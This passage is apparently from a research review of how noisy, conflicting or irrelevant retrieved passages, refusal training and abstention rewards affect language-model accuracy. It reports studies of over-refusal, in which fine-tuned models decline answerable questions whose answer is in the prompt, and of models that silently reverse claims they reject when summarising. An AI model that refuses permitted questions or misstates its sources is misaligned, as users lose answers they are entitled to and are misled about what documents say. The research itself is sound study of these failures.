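Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this skill with yes-or-no questions about causes. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples with written reasoning raised its accuracy from 60–75 percent to about 90 percent when the prompt added a new fact. When the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, accuracy was near the 50 percent expected from guessing, and fine-tuning improved it only slightly. When the prompt included irrelevant statements, fine-tuning improved GPT-4o's accuracy but reduced that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

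Other kinds of training can make models less faithful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in one claim, which the model agreed with in one version and rejected in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99.0 percent of the documents with claims it agreed with, but only 66.7 percent of those with claims it rejected.

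The gap grew most during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, it rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent. There are good reasons not to spread health misinformation, but a silent reversal misleads the reader about what the source says. Zahraei and colleagues also accept a faithful summary with a separate warning. This seems a better way to handle a claim the model classifies as false.

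### The cost of teaching a model to refuse

Models differ greatly in how often they refuse, even without special training. Park and Lee told several models to reply "unanswerable" if the search results did not contain the answer. On Natural Questions, Gemma did so for 52.4 percent of unanswerable questions and Llama 2 for 2.8 percent. But Gemma also refused 28.6 percent of answerable questions, compared with 0.7 percent for Llama 2, so a high score on unanswerable questions may simply mean that a model refuses often.

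*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured what refusal training does when the answer is in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and tested it on Chinese questions with ten passages each. One passage contained the answer in the first test, and none did in the second. The table shows the percentage of all questions in each group, calculated from the paper's refusal rates and precision.

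| Training | One gold passage: correct | Refused | No gold passage: correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 53.0 | 36.3 |
| Gold passages, always answer | 82.7 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Gold and bad passages, always answer | 82.0 | 0.0 | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| No passages, refuse if unknown | 79.3 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 71.7 |
| Bad passages, refuse if unknown | 64.3 | 23.0 | 33.3 | 24.3 | 42.3 |
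| Both kinds of bad-passage training | 82.7 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 53.0 | 6.0 |

"Unknown" means that the model could not reliably answer the question unaided.

Compared with the clean-trained baseline, training on bad passages with refusals cut wrong answers from 60.0 to 24.3 percent when there was no gold passage. But when there was a gold passage, correct answers fell from 82.7 to 64.3 percent, and the model refused 23.0 percent of the questions even though the answer was in its prompt. It had learned to refuse whenever its weights lacked the answer, and no training example had taught it to take an answer from a passage.

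The paper's main accuracy score, 78.7 percent, makes this loss look much smaller because it counts many of those refusals as correct. Zhou and colleagues based their labels on what the model knew without a passage and did not change them when a gold passage was present, though they advise caution in reading the refusal scores for that test.

Adding examples with gold passages restored accuracy to 82.7 percent but almost eliminated refusals. Training on gold and bad passages without any refusals left accuracy only 0.7 points below the clean-trained baseline. The large loss therefore came from teaching the model to refuse, not from the bad passages.

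*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) found a similar trade-off. It tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, including 300 about features added after the searchable documents were saved. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give 0 points. The correct answer was 4, so the model had treated a new item as a made-up one.

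Thakur and colleagues also tested three models fine-tuned to abstain. Trust-Align 3B correctly declined to answer 89.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 percent for the model it was built on. But it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable ones. The search system had found the right passage for 91 percent of the answerable questions, so the model must have refused at least 47 percent of all answerable questions with the passage in its prompt. After fine-tuning, all three models refused more questions of both kinds, and Thakur and colleagues concluded that the training had moved them along the existing trade-off without improving it.

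One of the three, *Abstain-R1* (2026), learned to follow a refusal with a clarifying question or a note of what information is missing. That makes a needless refusal less harmful, since the user can supply the missing detail.

### Rewarding the right refusals

Reinforcement learning can reduce the downside of refusal by adjusting the reward for each question. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal a fixed reward $r$. A model with probability $p$ of being right gets a higher expected reward by refusing whenever $p < r$.

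Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found that even a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing led Qwen2.5-7B to refuse 99.9 percent of questions when they trained it to search Wikipedia from scratch. The model probably found few correct answers early in training, so refusing was an easier way to earn a reward.

Their alternative estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly before this training begins. The starting reward for refusal is

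$$
r = 1 - \max(p, 0.05)^{\gamma}
$$

where a smaller $\gamma$ encourages the model to try. With $\gamma = 0.2$, a refusal earns 0.13 if the model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and 0.45 if it has a 5 percent chance. The method also lowers the reward if the model refuses too often and raises it if the model refuses too seldom.

The table shows results for models that had first learned from examples of successful searches. The figures are averages over three sets of multi-hop questions.

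| Reward for refusal | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Adjusted, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The adjusted reward cut wrong answers by 15.7 points and correct answers by only 2.3. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to about as many wrong answers but cut correct ones by 6.4 points. Refusal training can therefore remove fairly few correct answers if it accounts for what the model can already do.

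But these results come from ordinary Wikipedia searches, and the tests by Zhou, Thakur and their colleagues also mostly concern missing answers. A counterfactual passage seems to supply the answer, so a model that has learned to refuse only when the answer is missing may repeat the false one. To refuse, the model would also have to detect that the passage conflicts with the knowledge in its weights or with another passage.

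### Does any technique work best on all three kinds of passage?

*CUB*, first released in May 2025, compares seven techniques on 11 models, using gold, conflicting and irrelevant passages. One is an adapted version of knowledge-aware fine-tuning. The others change the prompt, have the model check its own use of the passage, or alter the model's calculations as it answers.

No technique was best on all three kinds of passage. Some made models better at following conflicting passages but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones, and others did the reverse. On Natural Questions and on DRUID, a set of real claims to fact-check, the average gain across all passages was close to zero for every technique.

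On Natural Questions, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B gave the passage's answer for 74.2 percent of gold and conflicting passages, but kept its original answer for only 46.3 percent of irrelevant ones. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that checked its own work gave the passage's answer less often, at 59.1 percent, but kept its original answer more often when the passage was irrelevant, at 73.3 percent.

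On DRUID, the self-checking method seemed to do well at both, scoring 74.3 and 94.1 percent with a 32-billion-parameter model. But only about 17 of the 4,302 test examples had irrelevant passages, so the 94.1 percent is probably 16 correct answers out of 17.

Simple tests can also make a technique look better than it is. Several techniques scored almost perfectly on conflicting passages in CounterFact, which uses short made-up statements, but brought no comparable improvement on Natural Questions or DRUID.

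The benchmark counts following a conflicting passage as success, even when the passage is false. A technique that helped a model resist falsehoods would therefore lose points. Developers who want a model to resist or refuse need to score answers differently before using the benchmark to choose a technique.

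## Why can robustness come free, and when must it cost accuracy?

Training on passages that lack the answer lowers a model's accuracy on gold passages very little, yet no technique for handling conflicts has worked best on every kind of passage. The difference depends largely on whether the model can tell bad passages from good ones. If it can, it can ignore the bad ones and still use the good ones, so it doesn't have to lose accuracy. But if a false passage looks exactly like a true one, a model that rejects the false passage will also reject true ones.

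Many real cases fall in between, because the model's own knowledge gives it a partial clue.

### When the model can recognise a bad passage

Under Shen and colleagues' definition, a robust model uses the passage if it contains the answer, and otherwise answers from memory (the knowledge in its weights). With gold, distracting and irrelevant passages, a model can do this without losing accuracy on the gold ones, because the text shows whether the answer is there. This helps explain why making half of the training examples distracting lowered accuracy by only about a point.

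Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, describe the same idea mathematically. They combine a predictor $g$, which uses only what it memorised in training, with a predictor $h$, which uses only the context:

$$
f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\, g(x) + (1 - \alpha(\tilde{x}))\, h(\tilde{x})
$$

Here $x$ is the query and $\tilde{x}$ is the query with its context. The gate $\alpha$ can vary by input. Ideally, it is 1 where memory has the lower expected error and 0 elsewhere, so the combination does at least as well as either predictor alone. Their context consists of labelled examples instead of passages, but the logic is the same.

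A model can learn such a gate only if its training data includes both cases. That is why training only on irrelevant passages sharply cut accuracy on gold passages, while training on a mixture avoided most of the loss.

The theory also predicts that the balance between memory and context can shift during training. Memory becomes more accurate each time a fact recurs, while irrelevant examples in the context limit the accuracy of the context-based predictor. For common facts, memory may eventually become more accurate than the context-based predictor, and the model then stops using the context. Chan and colleagues found a related effect in Gemini Nano 1, a small Google model, which became worse at learning from context after they fine-tuned it to memorise certain data.

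### When nothing marks a false passage

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the opposite case. Suppose a language model answers correctly from memory with probability $m$. A share $p$ of passages contain a wrong answer, and the rest contain the right one. Errors in memory and in the passages are independent, and nothing in the text marks the false passages.

| Policy | Accuracy on true passages | Accuracy on false passages | Overall accuracy |
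|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the passage | 1 | 0 | $1 - p$ |
| Always follow memory | $m$ | $m$ | $m$ |

The choice matters only when the passage and memory disagree and one of them is right. The passage is the right one with probability $(1-p)(1-m)$, and memory is with probability $pm$. Following the passage is therefore better when

$$
(1-p)(1-m) > pm \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p + m < 1
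$$

Suppose nothing in a model's input distinguishes true passages from false ones, and the model's memory is right 70 percent of the time. If 20 percent of passages are false, following the passage gives 80 percent accuracy, which is better than memory. If 40 percent are false, following the passage gives only 60 percent, so memory is better. But a model that switches to memory drops from 100 to 70 percent on true passages. More data or a better training method cannot prevent this loss, because the model still has no way to tell which passages to follow.

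During fine-tuning, $p$ is the share of bad passages in the training data, which may be much higher than in deployment. In the extreme case, the model trains only on irrelevant passages, so $p$ is 1. The passage never supplies the answer, so any model that knows anything does best by ignoring it.

Training on familiar facts can have a similar effect by raising $m$. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports a finding by Goyal and colleagues that a model relies more on memory after fine-tuning on many questions it can already answer. If memory is nearly always right on the training questions, even a few false passages make it worthwhile to ignore all passages. The paper's remedy is to add examples in which the model's memory disagrees with the passage and the target answer comes from the passage.

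Without special training, models that know the answer often follow passages far more than they should. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5 percent of questions correctly with no passage, but only 42.0 percent when given a misleading passage with a substituted answer. At 91.5 percent accuracy from memory, always ignoring the passage would be more accurate than always following it once more than 8.5 percent of passages were false. Some existing remedies the paper tested recovered more true answers but substantially reduced accuracy on faithful passages.

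Smaller models can follow misleading context even more often. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on questions with a misleading passage. Of the answers the models gave, 59.6 percent repeated the false answer planted in the passage, and only 4.3 percent were correct answers from memory.

Clumsy substitutions mark a passage as false, which can make robustness seem to reduce accuracy less than it does. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) guards against this by pairing each misleading context with a correct one that has the same style, the same type of source and about the same level of confidence, so a model can't do well on both by learning to spot odd phrasing.

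### Overriding the passage only when memory is confident

Models recall some facts much more reliably than others, so they can answer some questions from memory and others from the passage. Suppose a model's confidence is calibrated, meaning it is right 90 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident. It should override a conflicting passage only when its confidence exceeds $1 - p$.

For example, suppose 20 percent of passages are false, which puts the threshold at 80 percent. The model answers 30 percent of questions with 90 percent confidence and is below the threshold on the rest. If it uses memory for the first group:

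- Accuracy on true passages falls by 3 points, because memory is wrong on a tenth of those questions.
- Accuracy on false passages rises by 27 points, because memory is right on the other nine tenths.
- Overall accuracy rises by $0.2 \times 27 - 0.8 \times 3 = 3$ points.

More generally, if the model overrides the passage on a share $s$ of questions with confidence $c$, it gains $sc$ on false passages and loses $s(1-c)$ on true ones. The ratio of gain to loss is

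$$
\frac{c}{1-c}
$$

At 90 percent confidence, the model gains 9 points on false passages for each point it loses on true ones, and at 99 percent it gains 99. A model can therefore resist many falsehoods while losing little accuracy on true passages, but only about facts it knows well.

In Tu and colleagues' experiment, including defective passages in Llama's answering examples had a similar effect. Llama gained about 8.5 points on fully counterfactual results for each point it lost on unaltered ones. The comparison is loose because even the unaltered results contained search errors.

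The same policy can lower overall accuracy in a cleaner collection. If only 5 percent of passages are false, the model in the example gains $0.05 \times 27$ points and loses $0.95 \times 3$, for a net loss of 1.5 points. At 90 percent confidence, overriding the passage raises accuracy only if more than 10 percent of passages are false.

Some 2024 models were already fairly good at choosing between their own answer and the context. *ClashEval* (2024) separated cases in which only the model's own answer was right from cases in which only the context was right. Claude Opus kept its own answer in 58.5 percent of the first group and 4.2 percent of the second. For GPT-4o, the figures were 32.7 and 4.1 percent. Claude Opus therefore rejected false context much more often than GPT-4o, but rejected true context about as rarely. This suggests that choosing better between the two can make a model considerably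 more robust with almost no loss of accuracy when the context is true.

### Why one policy can't suit every collection

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, extend this reasoning to models that can also decline to answer. They award 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Let $\pi$ be the share of contexts that are right, so that $\pi = 1 - p$. A policy that takes no account of $\pi$ has the expected score

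$$
S(\pi) = \pi\, S(1) + (1-\pi)\, S(0)
$$

Plotted against $\pi$, a fixed policy's score is a straight line between its score when every context is right and its score when every context is wrong. The best possible score at each $\pi$ forms a convex curve that lies on or above every such line. A fixed policy may touch the curve in one place, but it falls below the curve wherever another policy is better.

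A fine-tuned model with no information about its sources is a fixed policy in this sense. The share of noise in its training data amounts to an assumption about how reliable the passages it receives will be.

Pham Van and Tran tested thirteen methods on GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question the same and changes only the accompanying facts. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the context, or let the model decide whether to follow it, scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when the key fact was wrong. Methods that started from the model's memory avoided those losses, but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were right.

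They also proved that a model can't resolve a conflict between the context and its own knowledge from the size of the disagreement alone. A large disagreement shows that one source is probably wrong, but not which one. AdaCAD gives the context more influence as the disagreement grows. When the context was wrong, AdaCAD gave it nearly the same average weight whether Llama 3.1 8B could answer the question unaided (0.375) or not (0.367). On questions that Llama could answer unaided but that came with a wrong context, it answered 69.7 percent incorrectly with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9 percent with an ordinary prompt.

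Their alternative has the model write down what it knows, estimates how reliable each note is, and lets the user state the expected share of right contexts. If the system was trained with a share $\pi_0$, it adjusts the estimated probability $P$ of each answer that comes from the context:

$$
\operatorname{logit} P' = \operatorname{logit} P + \operatorname{logit} \pi - \operatorname{logit} \pi_0
$$

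The logit is the logarithm of the odds. If 25 percent of the contexts in training were right and the user expects 75 percent to be right, the odds of each such answer become nine times as high. A probability of 60 percent rises to about 93 percent.

This system scored 45.3 on GRACE, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. Its advantage disappeared as the share of correct contexts approached 100 percent, where following the context is best. On questions about housing law, it scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. The model got 60 percent of those questions wrong unaided, so its memory was little help.

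### How helpful documents can weaken memory

*Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, Johns Hopkins University, August 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence of a trade-off. It proposes that a model has less need to store information in its weights if its training prompts already supply it.

They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Each prompt included eight one-sentence documents written by another language model. In different training runs, zero, four or all eight were on-domain, meaning they came from the question's own field and supported the correct answer. The rest came from another field. For a psychology question about which illness resembles anxiety, an on-domain document described an overactive thyroid, and an off-domain one described how firms set prices.

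The researchers then tested each model with eight supporting documents, no documents, and eight conflicting documents. The conflicting documents steered the model towards a wrong answer without naming it, so they were subtler than the usual counterfactual passage. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the four fields. The column headings show how many of the eight training documents were on-domain.

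| Model | Supporting: 0 | 4 | 8 | No documents: 0 | 4 | 8 | Conflicting: 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.7 | 72.9 | 73.8 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 23.2 | 25.6 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| 1.7B | 68.5 | 81.2 | 79.6 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 37.0 | 32.2 | 22.6 | 17.7 |
| 4B | 81.2 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 49.1 | 39.0 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| 8B | 84.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 55.9 | 41.5 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
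| 14B | 86.3 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 43.0 | 30.2 | 28.5 |

Going from zero to eight on-domain documents raised average accuracy from 73.6 to 84.1 percent with supporting documents, but lowered it from 49.2 to 44.7 percent with no documents and from 36.3 to 20.2 percent with conflicting ones. The drop with no documents was statistically significant for every model except the 8B one.

The training questions, target answers and number of documents stayed the same, so the relevance of the documents is the likely cause. Before fine-tuning, the models averaged 77.6 percent with supporting documents and 29.8 percent with conflicting ones. Training with off-domain documents lowered the first figure and raised the second, while training with on-domain documents did the reverse.

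Larger models lost less accuracy by ignoring their documents. For the 0.6B model, off-domain training gives higher accuracy than on-domain training only if more than 61 percent of the test documents are conflicting. That threshold falls with every increase in size, to 19 percent for the 14B model. The simple model above predicts this pattern, because better memory lowers the share of false passages above which following memory is the better policy.

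However, this experiment differs from mixing false passages into the training data. No training prompt contained a conflicting document, and every prompt in a run had the same number of on-domain documents. No run combined questions that had helpful documents with questions that had only unhelpful ones, so training did not reward learning when to switch sources. The results show a trade-off between two one-sided kinds of training, and mixing the two might partly avoid it.

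The runs with four on-domain documents weakly suggest this. Their average accuracy with supporting documents was 84.0 percent, almost the same as in the runs with eight. They scored 2.4 points higher with no documents and 1.7 points higher with conflicting ones. But every prompt in those runs contained four helpful documents, so the models were never trained to answer without any.

### The theory and the gradients

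Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that a longer context can reduce how much a model needs to store. Let $\mathcal{I}(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the expected error at or below $\rho$. Then

$$
\mathcal{I}_{\text{long}}(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_{\text{short}}(\rho)
$$

The proof is that a model with a long context can ignore the extra text and act like a model with a shorter context, so it never needs to store more information in its weights. This shows that the weights can hold less information, but not that training will produce such weights. The theorem also concerns longer contexts, whereas the fine-tuning experiment kept the number of documents fixed and changed their relevance. The theorem therefore explains why the trade-off is possible but does not predict its size.

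The researchers compared gradients, which show how strongly each training step pushes on different weights, to see where learning took place. Each layer of these models has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which earlier research links to stored facts. Training with eight on-domain documents shifted the gradients towards attention, compared with training without documents. The shift occurred in all 20 combinations of model and field and was significant in 19.

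To test whether this shift matters, the researchers also trained three of the smaller models with eight on-domain documents, updating either the attention modules or the feed-forward networks. Models with updated attention scored 2.2 to 9.0 points higher with supporting documents, but 5.9 to 12.0 points lower with conflicting ones. Choosing which modules to train is thus another way to trade accuracy with one kind of document for accuracy with the other.

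The trade-off did not appear in every task. In small models trained from scratch on artificial puzzles, adding worked examples to the prompt increased dependence on context for operations on bits and strings, but had no consistent effect on digit arithmetic or a simple cipher. A proposed explanation is that models come to depend on context when using it is easier than learning the rule.

### Does the trade-off in image recognition carry over?

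Image classifiers are a well-known example of robustness lowering accuracy. In adversarial training, a classifier learns from images with small pixel changes chosen to cause as many errors as possible. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. These are their results for the largest pixel changes they tried.

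| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Half unaltered, half attacked | 84.7% | 37.6% |
| Attacked | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 7.5 points even when half the training images were unaltered. Making half of the training passages distracting caused a far smaller loss.

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss with a theoretical example. One feature of the input predicts the right label with probability $r$, and an attacker can't change it. Many weaker features together predict the label almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse them all. If a classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs is at least $1 - \delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

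$$
\frac{r}{1-r}\,\delta
$$

With $r = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99 percent accurate on unaltered inputs can be at most 19 percent accurate under attack. The ratio is the same as in the passage example, where memory corresponds to the feature the attacker can't change and the passage to the features the attacker controls.

But real images may not fit this example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different categories differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical attack changes each value by at most 0.031, too little to turn one category into another. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust in principle, and the paper attributes the loss of accuracy to current training methods.

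Training for robustness can lower accuracy even if a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved that adding altered examples with correct labels can increase error on unaltered inputs in linear regression, and that robust self-training avoids this increase in that setting. When Yang and colleagues combined a version of robust self-training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, accuracy on unaltered photographs of house numbers rose from 92.4 to 95.2 percent, still below the 96.7 percent from ordinary training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, a gap of about 8 points remained.

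The separation argument also applies to distracting and irrelevant passages, but not to counterfactual passages about facts the model doesn't know, because these can look exactly like true passages.

Ordinary search errors are also not designed to defeat a particular model, although an attacker's documents may be. This makes a smaller loss of accuracy likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) cites studies that found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness for image corruptions as well as deliberate attacks.

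The amount of training data may also matter. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training examples, especially with handwritten digits. With more examples, the benefit shrank and eventually became a loss. Many experiments with noisy passages use only a few thousand questions, so a finding that noisy training doesn't reduce clean accuracy might not hold with a much larger training set.

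### Noise as a regulariser

Noise can also improve clean accuracy by acting as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. The review *Quantum machine learning* (2017) describes a 1995 result showing that, for neural networks, training on slightly noisy inputs is approximately the same as training on clean inputs with a regularising penalty on large weights.

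For linear regression the match is exact, as *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) explains. Suppose a model predicts $y$ from inputs $x$ with weights $\beta$, and independent random noise $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ affects each input. The expected squared error is

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(y - (x+\varepsilon)\cdot\beta)^2\big] = (y - x\cdot\beta)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2
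$$

The first term is the error on clean inputs, and the second is the penalty on large weights. A moderate penalty can improve accuracy on new data when the training set is small.

Random dates come closest to meeting these assumptions, since they usually leave the target answer correct and don't point to any particular wrong answer. But a changed date is not a small numerical disturbance, so the equation doesn't apply directly. Counterfactual passages fit the assumptions much less well, because each one points to a specific wrong answer.

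The penalty also reduces the weight on whichever inputs are noisy. By analogy, if only the passages are noisy, a language model would learn to rely less on them. That would help a model that had been copying from them too readily, but it could hurt one that was already using them well.

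## Does the finding hold for other tasks and for stronger models?

Most of the experiments so far trained models of 13 billion parameters or fewer to answer factual questions from passages. Researchers have since added noise to arithmetic problems, written instructions, and the output of search engines and other tools. Models trained this way usually do about as well on clean inputs as models trained without noise, and sometimes slightly better. The main exceptions are agents trained with noise in every attempt, and search agents trained on false results for questions they could answer from memory.

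Stronger models could still benefit from such training. Those tested in 2025 and 2026 handled ordinary search results well but made many errors when given misleading text.

### Arithmetic problems with irrelevant facts

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark that controls how much irrelevant information an arithmetic problem contains. A program generates a network of quantities, finds the chain of calculations that leads to the answer, and adds quantities that the answer doesn't depend on. It then turns the network into sentences and shuffles them.

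In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the model must work out how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. A hard version adds 14 sentences about other shops. These sentences are answer-preserving noise because none of them hides or contradicts the answer. The model can't answer from memory because the program made up the numbers.

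Step accuracy is the share of solutions in which every equation is correct and uses only quantities the model has already defined. Path accuracy requires the right quantities and dependencies but allows arithmetic errors.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on 30,000 problems that took 2 to 15 steps to solve. For two-step problems, light noise meant up to two added quantities, medium noise three or four, and hard noise at least five. The table shows step accuracy in percent, including on problems longer than any in training.

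| Training problems | No distractors, 2–15 steps | No distractors, 16–22 steps | Distractors, 2–15 steps | Distractors, 16–22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0 | 17.1 | 35.9 | 13.2 |
| Light noise | 67.3 | 7.1 | 64.8 | 6.9 |
| Medium noise | 69.4 | 10.0 | 65.8 | 7.2 |
| Hard noise | 82.3 | 19.9 | 78.0 | 18.6 |
| Mixed noise | 78.1 | 15.6 | 73.2 | 15.3 |

Training on hard noise more than doubled accuracy on problems with distractors and up to 15 steps, and accuracy on clean problems stayed the same. But training on light noise lowered clean accuracy by almost 15 points, medium noise by about 13, and mixed noise by about 4.

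It would be strange for a little noise to do serious harm when a lot did none. The light set was also nearly clean, with no distractors in problems of 11 or more steps. Another difference between the training sets, or chance variation between runs, may explain part of the loss. The paper mentions no repeat runs, so the good result for hard noise is also less certain than it looks.

Yang and colleagues report path accuracy only for problems with distractors. When these problems had up to 15 steps, the clean-trained model found the right path 41.3 percent of the time, but its step accuracy was 35.9 percent. Irrelevant facts therefore seem to have disrupted its arithmetic as well as its choice of quantities. The model trained on mixed noise had a path accuracy of 74.7 percent and a step accuracy of 73.2 percent.

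A model trained on both clean and noisy problems scored 71.2 and 70.0 percent on the same two measures. This setup is the closest parallel to training on a mixture of gold and bad passages, but the paper doesn't report that model's accuracy on clean problems.

Full fine-tuning produced more robust models than LoRA, whereas Shen and colleagues often found LoRA better with distracting passages. This may be because GSM-DC requires a small model to learn a new skill, including arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 5. Updating more weights probably helps it do so.

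The researchers also tried using a second model to score partial solutions and keep the most promising ones. For the model trained on hard noise, this raised accuracy on the longer problems with distractors from 18.6 to 24.2 percent. For the clean-trained model, accuracy on the shorter problems with distractors rose only slightly, from 35.9 to 36.4 percent, so this method could not replace training on noise.

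### Instructions with missing and shuffled words

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras studied noise in the instruction itself in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (October 2025). They fine-tuned four models on about 123,000 instruction-response pairs, after deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words in some of the instructions. For example, "Translate the sentence into French" became "Translate sentence French". They left the accompanying text and the target responses unchanged.

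The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with clean instructions. The percentages in the headings are noise shares.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.9 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 80.6 | 80.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
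| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 82.0 |

Qwen2.5 7B scored between 80.0 and 81.1 percent at every noise share. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest loss, 2.1 points at 50 percent noise, but lost almost nothing at 100 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, noise changed clean accuracy by at most half a point.

However, fine-tuning on clean instructions raised Qwen2.5 7B's GSM8K score by only 0.7 points. When training changes a model so little, noise in the training data can do little harm.

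The benefit was clearer on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With every test instruction corrupted, Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.9 percent before fine-tuning, 50.6 after fine-tuning on clean instructions and 54.8 after fine-tuning with half the instructions corrupted. It seems that clean fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to wording and that including corrupted instructions prevented this.

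The GSM8K scores with corrupted test instructions are not reliable. After clean training, Qwen2.5 7B reportedly scored 12.6 percent when a quarter of the instructions were corrupted and 44.6 percent when all of them were. More corruption should not raise the score that much. The scores are close to what the model would get if every uncorrupted question in those tests received no credit. The clean scores in the table come from a separate test and look normal.

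A misspelled instruction makes the task harder to read, but the accompanying text often shows what to do. Unlike a false passage, the misspelling doesn't assert a wrong answer, so it never creates a conflict between the model's memory and its context. The flat scores support the earlier result for false dates, which also left most answers intact, but they don't show that training on counterfactual passages is harmless.

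They also fit Shen and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning mostly teaches format. In a separate experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every instruction but left the responses intact, so the model could still learn the format from them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.0 percent on GSM8K after this training, compared with 56.0 percent after training on the original instructions.

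### Agents that search and use tools

An agent is a model that takes several actions in sequence, such as running a search, reading the results and deciding what to search for next. One bad result can affect everything that follows. Researchers often train agents by reinforcement learning, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) notes that training with real search engines can be slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. Some teams use simulated search instead, which also lets them control the noise in the results.

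*ZeroSearch* (2025) describes a system in which a language model plays the search engine and writes five short documents for each query. The prompt asks it for either "useful" or "noisy" documents. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability of asking for noisy ones is

$$
p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m} - 1}{b - 1}\,(p_e - p_s)
$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities and $b$ is usually 4. Halfway through training, only a third of the increase has taken place. The agent thus learns the basic task before it has to deal with many bad documents.

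*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how such training affects performance without noise. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on simulated tasks that required tools. Some tool results were error messages, some were cut short, and others contained false information or needless detail. The simulated users could also be vague, inconsistent or long-winded.

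The agent attempted each task many times, with noise in at most half of the attempts. Chen and colleagues compared each attempt only with others of the same type, clean or noisy. Otherwise, training could have penalised a sensible action just because a tool had failed. They increased the noise whenever the gap in success rates between clean and noisy attempts fell below 5 percentage points.

They tested the agents on six kinds of customer-service, delivery and travel tasks. On the clean versions, training with noise beat the same method without noise on all six for both models. The average gain was 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger, compared with 3.8 and 4.7 points on the noisy versions.

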